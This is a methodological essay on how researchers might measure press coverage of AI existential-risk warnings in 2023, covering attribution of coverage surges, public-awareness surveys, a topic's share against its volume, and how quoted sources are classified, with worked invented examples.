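| Added by the second warning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 56 | 32 | 20 | 188 |
| Count in the archive | 120 | 90 | 60 | 125 | 91 | 60 | 42 | 588 |

A researcher would see only the bottom row, with 588 items and an excess of 448. The first warning added more items than the second, both on its peak day and over the whole week. Day four is the busiest day in the bottom row only because 25 items about the first warning were still appearing when the second arrived. Anyone who dates the surge by its busiest day would therefore attribute it to the second warning.

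There are several ways to divide the 448 items, and they give very different answers.

| How the researcher divides the excess | First warning | Second warning |
|---|---|---|
| True values in the invented example | 260 | 188 |
| Gives everything from day four onwards to the second warning | 210 | 238 |
| Uses day three as the baseline for the second warning | 370 | 78 |
| Projects the first warning's decline at a steady percentage | 268 | 180 |
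| Projects the first warning's decline in a straight line | 220 | 228 |

Using the previous day as a baseline is the worst choice here. It treats 60 items a day as normal when coverage was still falling back to 20, and it gives the second warning minus 18 items on day seven. Projecting a steady percentage decline, which assumes a fixed half-life, comes closest. Excess coverage fell from 100 items to 40 in two days, or about 37 percent a day. Continuing at that rate gives the first warning 58 more items after day three, compared with the actual 50. A straight line drawn through the same three days reverses the order of the two warnings, so a researcher should try both methods and report any change in the ranking.

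Reading the articles is slower but needs no projection. The researcher could assign each article to the event that its opening paragraphs report as new, and record any other warning it mentions separately. Roose's report of 30 May would then count towards the extinction statement, with the March letter recorded as a mention. Some articles will belong equally to two events, such as a profile of Hinton that discusses his resignation and his signature on the statement. Counting these shared articles separately gives each event a low figure that excludes them and a high figure that includes them.

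Sorting articles by subject, however carefully, shows what they were about but not why editors published them. It therefore can't show how much coverage the statement would have received if Hinton had stayed at Google. His departure may have made his signature more newsworthy four weeks later, and the pause letter may have made editors more willing to run stories about AI and extinction.

Some of the real events are easier to separate than the invented ones, and others are harder. Hinton's departure came 33 days after newspapers first covered the pause letter, which is long enough to see how the letter's coverage was declining. Altman's testimony and the extinction statement were two weeks apart. Projection can't separate the effect of Yudkowsky's TIME article from that of the pause letter, because the article came out on the day newspapers first covered the letter.

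Many newspapers publish less at weekends and on public holidays, which can distort daily comparisons. The extinction statement appeared on a Tuesday, and the Monday before it was a public holiday in both the United States and Britain, so comparing the two days would exaggerate the rise. The average of several earlier Tuesdays is a better daily baseline.

### Surveys as a check on readers' attention

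Newspapers can publish a great deal that few people read or remember. Surveys by the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of threats to humanity's survival, offer a rough check on whether the coverage reached people. They asked people to list the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. According to the Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, answers such as "robots" or "computers" counted as AI, but "technology" did not. The question doesn't mention AI, so it measures whether people think of AI without a prompt.

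The share of participants who named AI rose from 6.9 percent in December 2022 to 12.3 percent in April 2023. The Existential Risk Observatory called this "a growth of 178 percent", but the share grew by about 78 percent, to 178 percent of its December level.

These percentages come from small samples. The first round, described in Otto (2023), *Paper Summary*, had 500 American and Dutch participants, in ten surveys of 50. The April round had 350 participants, all in the United States, in seven surveys of 50. For the comparison between the rounds, the Observatory listed seven of the ten news articles and videos from December, omitting the three Dutch ones, so it probably used 350 people from that round as well. The percentages fit that number, since 24 out of 350 is 6.9 percent and 43 out of 350 is 12.3 percent. Later updates give a sample of 300, but no whole number of people out of 300 rounds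 to 6.9 percent.

The increase is therefore probably a difference of 19 people. If both groups had been random samples of Americans, the 95 percent confidence interval for the rise would run from about 1 to 10 percentage points. Chance would be unlikely to explain the whole increase, but the true change could be anything from a rise of about a tenth to almost a tripling.

The Observatory recruited both samples through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, so they were not random. In a comment on Otto's post, the researcher Peter Wildeford warned that Prolific's users are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74 percent of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. If that bias was the same in both rounds, the direction of the change could still be right even though neither percentage represents the country. The two rounds also questioned different people, so they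 don't measure how many individuals changed their minds.

The bigger limitation is that a before-and-after comparison captures the effects of everything that happened in between. The Observatory suggested that coverage of ChatGPT might explain the increase, and in April at least 80 percent of participants in every survey knew of the chatbot. But GPT-4 and the pause letter had also come out since December. ChatGPT was already public during the first round, so December is not a clean baseline for its effect. The April surveys took place before Hinton left Google and the extinction statement came out, so they can't show the effect of either event.

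The surveys were mainly experiments in which each group answered questions, saw one article or video, and then answered the questions again. The 6.9 and 12.3 percent figures come from the first set of answers. After reading Yudkowsky's TIME article, 48 percent of its 50 readers ranked AI higher among the causes of extinction or named it for the first time. For two Fox News items the figure was around 30 percent. This is decent evidence that such articles can make people think of AI as a possible cause of extinction for at least a few minutes. But there was no comparison group, and participants who had just read about AI destroying humanity could easily guess what the survey was about.

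Before Hinton left Google, one of the Fox News items had already quoted him, as an AI "godfather", saying it was "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity. A search for his name together with "extinction" or "humanity" therefore also needs a baseline from before his departure.

Readers of the Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* also objected that the survey would count someone as unaware if they knew the argument about AI and extinction but thought three other dangers were more likely. The Observatory replied that few people have three other serious extinction worries, and that asking directly for a probability is worse because many people give a number, sometimes a high one, without having thought about AI as a danger. The first round partly supports this reply. Before seeing any article, its 500 participants put the chance of extinction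 from AI at 13.5 percent on average, although few had named AI unprompted.

The next survey came in April 2024, after Hinton's departure, the extinction statement and the British summit. In it, 15 percent of respondents named AI, up from 12 percent a year earlier. With samples of around 300, a three-point difference could easily be due to chance, so there is no clear sign in the surveys that the warnings in May 2023 caused a lasting jump in awareness. The larger increases came later, to 24 percent in December 2025 and 34 percent in 2026.

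## Telling a rise in existential risk from a rise in all AI news

Newspapers wrote more about almost every aspect of AI in the first half of 2023, so the number of articles on existential risk would have grown even if journalists had been no more interested in it than before. Finding out whether the topic took up more of the AI news requires measuring its share of all AI articles.

Suppose a group of newspapers ran 2,000 AI items in February, 40 of them about existential risk, and 6,000 in May, 300 of them about existential risk.

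| All figures invented | February | May | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI items | 2,000 | 6,000 | 3 |
| Existential-risk items | 40 | 300 | 7.5 |
| Share | 2% | 5% | 2.5 |

The existential-risk count rose 7.5-fold, but AI news as a whole tripled, so existential risk's share of AI news rose only 2.5-fold. Measured as a multiple, growth in the count always equals growth in all AI news times growth in the share.

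Dividing the 260 extra items between the two kinds of growth is harder. If the share had stayed at 2 percent, May would have had 120 existential-risk items, 80 more than February. If the share had risen to 5 percent but the number of AI items had stayed at 2,000, May would have had 100, or 60 more than February. The other 120 extra items appeared only because both the share and the amount of AI news grew. A researcher can make either cause look like the main one by assigning all 120 to it.

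The count and the share can move in opposite directions. If there had been 90 existential-risk items in May instead of 300, the count would still have more than doubled, but the share would have fallen from 2 to 1.5 percent.

The number of articles about existential risk and their share of AI news both matter, but to different readers. Ryazanov and colleagues point out that people who read only about AI would notice a change in share, while people who read the news in general come across a topic more often whenever the number of articles about it rises.

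### How much AI news grew

Ryazanov and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison of AI news before and after ChatGPT. They collected 5,846 articles that mention AI from 18 free news sites, including the BBC, CNN, Fox News, Forbes, the Daily Mail and The Times of India. The articles date from 31 May 2022 to 31 May 2023, with ChatGPT's release in the middle.

The monthly average rose sixfold, from 132 articles before the release to 842 after it, but Ryazanov and colleagues write in their abstract that media attention "rose tenfold" and don't explain the difference. None of their totals rose that much. The closest is the total number of AI mentions, which rose about 8.5-fold because mentions per article also increased, from 8.8 to 11.8. "Tenfold" may come from comparing a quiet month with a busy one. Comparing single months also gives a larger rise for the headlines in *An Alien in the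 Newsroom*, which increased about fivefold between half-years and tenfold between single months. The sixfold figure is safer to cite because readers can check it against the monthly averages.

The growth also varied widely between outlets. Only about 1 percent of the collection's Fox News articles date from before ChatGPT, as do about 3.5 percent of its articles from MSN, which republishes other outlets' stories. BuzzFeed's coverage roughly tripled, while the five Indian sites increased theirs about tenfold. So the second half of the collection has a different mix of outlets from the first.

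A change in the mix of outlets can raise the overall share even if no outlet changes what it writes. For example, 2 percent of a business site's AI articles might concern extinction, compared with 10 percent of a tabloid's. If the tabloid goes from a tenth of the two outlets' combined AI articles to half, the overall share rises from 2.8 to 6 percent. Ryazanov and colleagues compared the pooled articles from each half-year, so some of the changes they found may come from changes in the mix. Calculating the share separately for each outlet would avoid this problem.

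### Warnings and catastrophes

Ryazanov and colleagues studied how journalists wrote about AI. They used frame semantics, a method from linguistics that sorts sentences by the situations they describe. A frame is a type of situation with roles to fill. In the question "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?", the word "warning" signals a warning frame, in which the artists are the speakers and the use of AI images is the topic. A program found 420,155 frames in 49,120 sentences that mention AI. The researchers picked out 19 types of frame related to danger, including theft, deception and weapons.

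| Measure | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Rise in count | Rise in share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All frames | 48,972 | 371,183 | 7.6-fold | – |
| All 19 danger frames | 861 | 8,146 | 9.5-fold | 1.25-fold |
| Warning | 37 | 845 | 23-fold | 3-fold |
| Risky situation | 116 | 1,644 | 14-fold | 1.9-fold |
| Catastrophe | 65 | 442 | 6.8-fold | None (0.9) |

The shares in the table are percentages of all frames. Danger frames rose from 1.76 to 2.19 percent, an increase of about a quarter that is very unlikely to be due to chance. Warnings rose far more, but they can be about cheating in exams as well as human extinction.

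Catastrophe frames are probably closer to existential risk, though they cover disasters of any kind. There were nearly seven times as many of them after ChatGPT, but coverage as a whole grew slightly more, so the higher count doesn't show that the press became more preoccupied with catastrophe. Their share of coverage fell slightly, though chance could easily produce a fall that small.

Ryazanov and colleagues also report that the proportion of articles with at least one danger frame rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the later articles contain about 73 tagged frames each, compared with 62 earlier, which gives each article more chances to include a danger frame. If danger frames were scattered at random and no more common than before, the proportion would still have risen to about 43 percent. The increase from 1.76 to 2.19 percent doesn't depend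 on the length of the articles.

Ryazanov and colleagues also counted articles that mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people. These rose from 15 in the first half of the year to 100 in the second, but their share of the total stayed at about 1.9 percent. The researchers found this somewhat unexpected, because many arguments about extinction concern AGI. But AGI is also a stated goal of companies such as OpenAI, and an article can mention it without discussing any danger. With only 15 articles in the first half, the true share could also have fallen by about 40 percent or risen by about 80 percent.

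### What kind of danger

A program that tags warnings can't identify what they are about, so two people, one with a background in computer science and the other in social science, each classified a sample of 200 sentences from before ChatGPT's release and 200 from after it. Every sentence contained at least one danger frame. They agreed on the basic classification (AI as a source of danger, a help against it, or neither) for about 80 percent of the sentences.

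| Danger from AI | Before: computer scientist | Before: social scientist | After: computer scientist | After: social scientist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or danger to humanity | 23 | 21 | 33 | 35 |
| Vague or very broad danger | 26 | 32 | 56 | 61 |
| Jobs | 6 | 5 | 11 | 16 |
| Crime and cheating | 9 | 4 | 17 | 16 |
| Specific reported cases | 6 | 0 | 11 | 7 |
| All sentences with AI as the danger | 70 | 62 | 128 | 135 |

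AI was the source of danger in about a third of the sampled sentences from before ChatGPT and about two thirds of those from after. Sentences in which AI helped to reduce a danger fell from 54 to 30 in one reader's count and from 57 to 24 in the other's.

Sentences about existential risk rose from about 11 percent to about 17 percent of the sampled sentences with danger language. The computer scientist found 10 more of these sentences, an increase that could easily be due to chance. The social scientist found 14 more, just enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. But sentences about other dangers from AI increased faster, so existential risk fell from about a third to about a quarter of the sentences that presented AI as the danger.

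Ryazanov and colleagues attribute the shift mainly to specific dangers such as fraud, and partly to vague worries. But the computer scientist counted 30 more sentences about vague dangers and only 18 more about jobs, crime and reported cases combined. The social scientist's increases were almost equal, at 29 and 30. Some of the vague sentences may well come from articles about extinction. "Hinton warned about the dangers of AI" would count as vague even if the next sentence said that AI could kill everyone. If that next sentence called AI "it", the collection might not include it, because the researchers kept only sentences that name AI.

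None of these figures isolates the spring surge. The collection ends one day after the extinction statement, and the averages for the second half-year combine the weeks after the pause letter with the winter's articles about chatbots. The comparison would therefore understate any sharp rise in the share in April and May, and it can't distinguish such a rise from one that had already happened in February, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot was in the news.

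### British headlines

For *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, Roe and Perkins (2023) collected 671 British newspaper headlines about AI from 1 January to 30 May 2023. They searched a Lexis news database for terms such as "AI", "ChatGPT" and "Bard" (Google's chatbot) and kept articles with one of the terms in the headline. The monthly totals were 38, 133, 127, 178 and 195. Roe and Perkins describe this rise as fivefold in their results section and threefold in their conclusion. Fivefold is correct, since 195 is 5.1 times 38.

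Even the correct multiple is weak evidence of the warnings' effect, because most of the growth came before them. The monthly total rose by 157 headlines between January and May, and 95 of those were added by February. May's total is only 1.5 times February's. March, which includes the first three days of newspaper coverage of the pause letter, had slightly fewer headlines than February.

Roe and Perkins also sorted the headlines by theme. The largest group was "Impending Danger", with 248 headlines (37 percent). One headline in this group reported Elon Musk's warning of "annihilation", but another was "Rise of the bots! AI to put quarter of jobs at risk", so the group covers much more than existential risk. But an article with a neutral headline can discuss extinction further down, so 37 percent is not a strict upper limit on the share of articles that discuss existential risk.

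The two researchers labelled every headline by month and theme but published the totals for each separately. Those totals show that danger was a common theme over the five months, but not whether it became more common. The researchers could find out by counting the themes in each month, though January's figures would be unreliable because it had only 38 headlines. To measure coverage of existential risk, they would also have to separate headlines like the one about annihilation from those about jobs.

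### Swedish opinion pages

The Swedish study by Bruinsma and colleagues comes closer to measuring coverage of existential risk because its coders separated long-term from short-term risk. Of the 74 opinion pieces, 11 were about long-term risk and 31 were mainly about short-term risk, meaning concrete problems such as racial bias in police facial recognition. The other 32 did not make risk part of their main argument.

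Bruinsma and colleagues found that the number of pieces grew markedly from January 2023, with the largest increase in those on short-term risk and only a modest one in those on long-term risk. They showed this in a graph of cumulative totals and didn't give separate counts for the periods before and after ChatGPT. Even with a modest increase in number, the share of pieces on long-term risk could have grown a lot if there were very few at first. For instance, an increase from 1 piece in 30 to 10 in 44 would have raised the share from 3 to 23 percent. Short-term risk therefore seems to have accounted for more of the growth, but the study doesn't show whether the share of long-term risk rose or fell.

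Part of the debate also came before the three warnings. On 18 February 2023, the newspaper Göteborgs-Posten published a piece that accused leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette and described ChatGPT as a small step from AGI. Six days later it ran a reply of sorts, whose title translates roughly as "Scare stories about AI hide the real problems". Study co-author Moa Johansson had co-written the second piece, so another coder classified it.

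Computer scientists had 15 author credits in the study, but none were for pieces on long-term risk. Thirteen were for pieces on short-term risk and two were for pieces without a main argument about risk. Mathematicians, economists and philosophers wrote most of the long-term pieces, and a data scientist was also among the authors. Politicians and people from advocacy groups wrote none of them. Opinion pages depend on who submits articles and which ones editors accept, so they are a poor guide to what reporters were covering.

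### Volume and tone in Dutch news

A larger count can also make it seem that coverage became more alarming. Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025), in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, tested this with 2,056 Dutch articles about ChatGPT from January to October 2023. They compared each outlet's monthly figures with its own average, which prevents changes in the mix of outlets from distorting the trend.

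The number of articles rose and then fell, but the tone did not become more negative. To measure tone, the researchers took every sentence that mentioned ChatGPT, translated it into English, and used a language model to rate it as negative, neutral or positive. The model's ratings matched a human reader's fairly well on a sample of 100 sentences. The share of negative sentences fell slightly over the ten months, while the share of neutral ones rose.

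Dubèl and colleagues also surveyed the same group of Dutch adults repeatedly. They estimated how much ChatGPT news each person had seen from the outlets that person normally used and what those outlets had published in the previous four weeks. Among people who hadn't yet heard of ChatGPT, the model predicted that 54 percent of those with high exposure would learn of it by the next survey, compared with 45 percent of those with low exposure. But exposure to more negative coverage didn't make people expect ChatGPT to have worse effects on society.

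The survey's average rating of ChatGPT dipped slightly around the time of the pause letter. On a scale from 1 (ChatGPT will make society worse) to 7 (better), the average answer was 3.58 in January and February, 3.32 in March and April, and 3.59 by September and October. The dip may not be an effect of the letter, because the averages come from different groups. Only people who had heard of ChatGPT answered this question, and many first heard of it between surveys.

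The Dutch results are good evidence that news about a technology can increase without becoming more hostile to it, but they can't show whether existential risk took up a larger share of the coverage. The collection leaves out any article about the extinction statement that didn't mention ChatGPT, and an included article could describe ChatGPT neutrally and then quote someone who expected AI to end humanity.

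### The share in longer samples

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The study used GPT-4o, a language model, to identify harms from AI and sort them into categories. Existential risks appeared in 7.24 percent of the 16,312 articles that reported a harm.

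That percentage is not a share of all AI news. The researchers started with 42,853 AI articles, most of which reported no harm. About 1,180 of them, or 2.8 percent, mentioned existential risks. Both percentages are correct, but only the lower one can be compared with the 2 and 5 percent in the invented example. GPT-4o made mistakes, although in a test it found at least 70 percent of the existential risks that human readers had identified.

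The same three researchers used different categories in a study of six countries over the same period. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) puts extinction and loss of control in a broad category that also includes AI systems that work badly. In the United States, 20 percent of the articles that reported a harm fell into this category, so existential risk alone must have had a smaller share.

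| Study | What the percentage counts | Out of | Dates | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roe and Perkins | Headlines about danger, including job losses | UK headlines about AI | January–May 2023 | 37% |
| Allaham and colleagues, six countries | Articles on AI safety, including faulty systems | US articles that report a harm | January 2022–October 2024 | 20% |
| Bruinsma and colleagues | Pieces mainly about long-term risk | Swedish opinion pieces about AI | January 2000–October 2023 | 15% |
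| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | Articles that mention existential risks | Articles that report a harm | January 2022–October 2024 | 7.2% |
| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | Articles that mention existential risks | All AI articles in the collection | January 2022–October 2024 | 2.8% |

Putting the percentages in date order wouldn't show a trend, because they measure different things and each one combines all the months in its sample. A share of 2.8 percent over 34 months could come from 2.8 percent every month, or from a high peak in spring 2023 with very little before and after it.

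### Evidence for a larger share

The best evidence that existential risk took up a larger share of AI news combines two results from Ryazanov and colleagues. Danger frames became 1.25 times as common, and existential risk became 1.4 or 1.7 times as common among sentences with those frames, depending on the reader. Multiplying these increases suggests that existential risk's share of all sentences about AI roughly doubled. Because the samples were small, the true multiple could be between about 1.1 and 3.5.

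This estimate assumes that a danger frame was about equally likely to share a sentence with another danger frame in both half-years, and it doesn't correct for the changing mix of outlets. The figures for AGI and catastrophe also stayed flat, which is another reason for caution. A rise in share after ChatGPT seems likely, but its size is very uncertain, and there is no good evidence of how much of it came from the three warnings.

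The evidence for a rise in volume is much stronger than for a rise in share. AI sentences grew more than sevenfold in the same collection, so if the share of existential-risk sentences doubled, their number rose about 15-fold, mostly because there was more AI news. The British headlines support only the rise in volume, and the Dutch articles show that volume can change without a matching change in tone. The newspaper study in which AI overtook nuclear war measures AI's share of articles about the apocalypse, not the share of AI news that is about existential risk.

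Ryazanov and colleagues offer to share their data on request, and each article has a publication date. A researcher could split the second half-year at 29 March, read a random sample of articles from each outlet before and after that date, and calculate the share for the nine weeks after the pause letter. The collection would need at least another month of articles to include the extinction statement.

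## Counting who was quoted

All three warnings made news partly because of who was behind them. Some critics objected that journalists were helping AI companies advertise how powerful their products were. Researchers can test part of that objection by sorting sources into groups and calculating each group's share. Published counts use different units and groups, and either difference can change the result a great deal.

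### People, quotations and articles

Three hypothetical articles all quote the same chief executive, seven times in total. Each also quotes a different professor, adding four quotations, and one article quotes a campaigner once.

| What the researcher counts (all figures invented) | Company | University | Campaign group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different people (5) | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Appearances, counting each person once per article (7) | 43% | 43% | 14% |
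| Quotations (12) | 58% | 33% | 8% |
| Articles that quote the group (3) | 100% | 100% | 33% |

Professors lead in the first row and the chief executive in the third. The number of different people quoted shows how widely journalists looked for sources, while the number of quotations gives a better indication of how much space each group got. The percentages in the last row add up to more than 100 because one article can quote several groups.

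Published studies don't always make it obvious whether they are counting people or appearances. *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, a study of ten German newspapers and magazines by Lüders, Promies and colleagues, reports 1,247 "actors" who made at least one statement about chatbots or the language models behind them. That total must be appearances, because Elon Musk accounts for 33 of them and Sam Altman for 32. The 145 people who turned up in more than one article made up 17 percent of everyone quoted, which implies about 850 different people. Musk and Altman therefore made up about 0.2 percent of the people quoted but had about 5 percent of the appearances.

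### Where to put Geoffrey Hinton

Most researchers sort sources by employer into groups such as companies, universities, campaign groups and governments. Until Hinton left Google, he belonged in two of these groups, because he worked for the company and was also an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto. After he left, he was still an emeritus professor, but his years at Google were the reason for the headlines.

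The choice would matter less if journalists had rarely quoted Hinton. Suppose that in April a group of newspapers quoted company people 48 times, academics 30 times, others 20 times and Hinton twice. Suppose also that in May they quoted Hinton 27 times and everyone else as often as before.

| How the researcher classifies Hinton (all figures invented) | Company | University | Former employee | Other |
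|---|---|---|---|---|
| April, as a Google employee | 50% | 30% | – | 20% |
| May, as an academic | 38% | 46% | – | 16% |
| May, still as a company source | 60% | 24% | – | 16% |
| May, as a former employee | 38% | 24% | 22% | 16% |
| Either month, leaving him out | 49% | 31% | – | 20% |

The company share falls by 12 points, rises by 10 or stays the same, depending on the rule used to sort people. A researcher who sorts them by current job, which seems the natural rule, would report that academics overtook companies in May 2023, a change due entirely to one man's resignation.

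It is safer to record each person's current job and any recent company tie, and to give the result with and without Hinton. Lüders and colleagues did something similar for scientists, noting whether each one's research was independent or connected to an organisation with its own interests. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) put former company employees in a separate category.

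Other sources are just as hard to classify. Musk runs companies, but he also gave money to the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the pause letter. Demis Hassabis is both a scientist and the head of Google DeepMind. Sorting by employer works badly for several of the most quoted people, though it works well for most people in the news.

### Industry voices before ChatGPT

Company sources were prominent in AI news well before the pause letter. The Reuters Institute's *An Industry-Led Debate* covers eight months of reporting in six British news outlets in 2018. It found that 33 percent of the distinct sources came from industry, almost twice the share from universities, figures that Nielsen, then the institute's director, repeated in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. Industry sources were also six times as common as government ones. Nearly 60 percent of the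 articles were about companies' products, announcements or initiatives, which largely explains why reporters turned to companies.

The 33 percent is a share of sources, but the European Journalism Observatory reported it as the share of articles based on industry sources. As the three imaginary articles show, a group can make up a fifth of the people quoted and still appear in every article.

Some of the academics in the news had ties to industry. *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, a 2019 factsheet from the Reuters Institute, covered the 150 most cited AI scholars at universities in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States. Researchers searched 114 major news outlets, going back to 1980, for each name together with words related to AI. Scholars with industry ties made up 16 percent of the 300 but received 64.8 percent of the news mentions. They received only 18.3 percent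 of the academic citations, so scientific standing doesn't explain the difference.

A statistical model in the same factsheet estimated that a scholar with industry ties had about 35 times as many mentions as one without in Britain, and 21 times as many in the United States. The researchers warned that these estimates were very uncertain, and the plain averages are lower. The 20 British scholars with industry ties had 56.6 percent of their country's mentions, or about 8.5 times as many per person as the other 130. In the United States, scholars with industry ties averaged about 11 times as many as the others.

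The researchers couldn't tell whether company publicity departments had helped these scholars into the news or companies had hired people who were already famous. Journalists also had their own reasons for going back to the same people. One British reporter described the habit of sticking with anyone who "has got a plausible manner and speaks well". Some journalists admitted taking quotations from other outlets' articles, so one interview could put a scholar in several newspapers. In each country, ten scholars received at least 70 percent of the mentions, and more than half of the scholars received none.

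Hinton's case in 2023 was ordinary in one respect, because the typical academic in the news was also a well-known AI professor with ties to a technology company.

For a baseline closer to ChatGPT's release, Vicsek and colleagues read 208 articles about AI published in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal from July 2021 to June 2022. They recorded which groups of people each article cited. Of the 208 articles, 155 (75 percent) cited people at companies, 134 (64 percent) cited researchers and engineers from outside companies, 35 cited government figures, 32 cited former company employees and eight cited activists.

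In the 208 newspaper articles from the year before ChatGPT, tone varied with the sources cited. Of the 52 articles that cited only people with a stake in the product under discussion, 71 percent focused mainly on its benefits, compared with 12 percent of the 41 that cited only people without a stake, or nobody. Of the articles that cited former employees, 56 percent focused mainly on drawbacks and 31 percent on benefits. Only a few of the 208 articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence.

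### New voices in 2023

Nerlich tracked the names in about 200 British newspaper articles on AI and existential risk from 2007 to June 2023. Journalists quoted the futurist Ray Kurzweil early on, but he later disappeared from her collection. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom appeared throughout. Martin Rees became prominent in 2012, and Musk's name appeared more often from 2015. Hinton, whom Nerlich called "a new player", and Altman joined them in 2023.

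Her account is based on reading the articles and gives no counts for individuals, so it can't show whether Hinton overtook Rees or by how much. Her search also favoured people who used the scholarly phrase "existential risk", as Bostrom and Rees did in their professional work. Still, her account shows that Bostrom and Rees had written about AI from outside the field, while Hinton and Altman had helped to build it. Sorting by employer would hide this difference, because Hinton and Rees would both count as academics after 1 May 2023, even though Hinton was newsworthy because he was warning about his own work.

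People who appeared often in the coverage didn't necessarily share the fear of extinction. In 2022 Rees told The Sunday Telegraph that people were "more likely to suffer from human stupidity than artificial intelligence".

*Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* (Horváthová, 2025), a master's thesis at the London School of Economics, looked at the same press over a shorter period. Horváthová searched British newspapers from 30 November 2022 to 30 May 2023 and found 423 articles, which fell to 196 from 33 newspapers after she removed accidental matches. This is one of the few published counts of existential-risk articles for the period, though her definition also includes autonomous weapons. The weekly number of search results peaked in May. Most of the articles mentioned existential risk only in passing.

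She then analysed five of the articles in depth. They often cited Altman, Musk and Hinton, and all their sources were men from wealthy Western countries. One of the few women to appear was the victim of a misused photograph. The articles gave few opinions from outside computer science, the AI industry and government, and tended to group professors and executives together as "experts". They usually introduced existential risk by quoting someone influential, said little about how a catastrophe might happen, and then moved on to jobs, disinformation or competition with China.

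Five articles are far too few to establish who was missing from British coverage. If a fifth of the 196 articles had quoted a woman, five picked at random would still include none about a third of the time. Horváthová chose hers for a variety of newspapers and attitudes rather than at random. She also disclosed that she already opposed the focus on distant catastrophes when she began. Her description of the five articles is useful, but the claim that the wider press left women out needs a count of all 196.

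Affiliations are also easy to get wrong. Horváthová's thesis names Bostrom as the founder of the Future of Life Institute, but he founded the similarly named Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. In a source count, that mistake would move one of the best-known people in the debate from a university to a campaign group.

João Magalhães and Rik Smit covered a longer period in a study for the journal Digital Journalism. They examined The New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023, which includes all three warnings. According to the University of Manchester's summary, *Less hype, more drama*, journalists in all three countries described AI as unavoidable but its direction as undecided, with governments, companies, experts and citizens struggling over it. All three newspapers often compared AI with nuclear weapons and climate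 change.

Magalhães thought journalists should have given more space to people who called for radical resistance to AI, and that treating AI as inevitable had served the interests of big technology companies. The summary has no percentages for any group of sources, so it supports a judgement about how the story was told but can't be compared with the counts from 2018 or 2021.

Lüders and colleagues, a German team, collected 905 articles about text-generating AI published from November 2022 to the start of April 2024. They used software to find personal names, then classified everyone quoted by hand. Of the 1,247 appearances, 375 were by people from companies and 372 by scientists, or about 30 percent each. Politicians made up 12 percent. Ryazanov and colleagues found that English-language coverage focused more on experts and political leaders after ChatGPT, but Lüders and colleagues noted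 that their own figures fitted poorly with the finding about political leaders.

German newspapers quoted scientists as often as executives, but much of the time they weren't asking the scientists how the technology worked. The researchers also classified sources by expertise and labelled about 730 appearances as expert. In about 41 percent of those, the source was someone able to build AI systems, usually from an AI or software company. People who judged the technology's moral and social consequences accounted for a quarter, and people who studied or explained it scientifically for a fifth. Only 147 of the scientists' 372 appearances were in this last group.

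Two other sources describe a turn towards well-known individuals and executives. The media monitoring company Cision (2023) wrote that Altman and Hinton "drove major visibility spikes" that year. Its chart counts articles about AI and marks events on the curve, so it shows when coverage rose but not how often anyone was quoted. An academic editorial, *AI hype in journalism*, argues that reporters relied on government officials when they wrote about automation and switched to technology executives once "AI" became the usual label. It describes a change over years of reporting and doesn't isolate the spring of 2023.

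### The New York Times a year later

*Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) provides the nearest American count after the surge. It covers AI articles in The New York Times from January to March 2024. Of the people quoted, 67 percent worked in the commercial technology industry, and the other 33 percent came from all other groups, including government, universities and campaign groups. Technology companies employed 61 percent of the people mentioned, while civil society organisations employed 3.5 percent.

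Barakat didn't say how many articles or people the sample included, which makes the 67 percent hard to assess. If the sample had 100 people, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 58 to 76 percent, and with 500 people it would run from about 63 to 71 percent. Barakat also didn't say whether someone quoted in ten articles counted once or ten times.

The sample seems to have been broad. It included an article about a lawsuit that Musk's company X had brought against a group that researches hate speech, and such a story would feature company representatives regardless of anyone's views on AI. None of the published figures concern extinction. They are good reason to think that industry voices still dominated one newspaper's AI coverage nine months after the extinction statement, but they aren't enough to conclude that the warnings caused this.

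| Study | What it counts | Outlets and dates | Companies | Universities and other researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters Institute | Different sources | Six UK outlets, eight months of 2018 | 33% | 17% |
| Vicsek and colleagues | Articles that cite the group | Three US newspapers, July 2021–June 2022 | 75% | 64% |
| Lüders and colleagues | Appearances | Ten German titles, November 2022–April 2024 | 30% | 30% |
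| Barakat | People quoted | The New York Times, January–March 2024 | 67% | Part of the other 33% |

The companies column is not good evidence that industry's share doubled between 2018 and 2024. The first and last rows come from different countries and may rest on different definitions of "industry". The second row can't be part of any trend because it is a share of articles, which is nearly always higher than a share of people.

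### The argument over who was speaking

The pause letter cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Within days of its release, the four replied that the letter focused on imaginary future minds and ignored harm that companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power. They and later critics objected that the warnings served companies' interests and drew attention away from present harms.

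Critics have offered two accounts of how a warning about extinction could help the companies that build AI. In the first, the warning works as advertising, because it implies that their product is very powerful. Stephen Marche argued this in The Guardian two weeks before the extinction statement, and his was the only one of Horváthová's five articles that really questioned the motives of the people giving the warnings. In the second, companies that call for regulation get to help write the rules and can shape them to suit themselves. Horváthová quotes a letter to the Financial Times in which Lewis Liu described the leading AI companies as both "shouting 'fire' in an empty theatre" and arriving with the fire engine.

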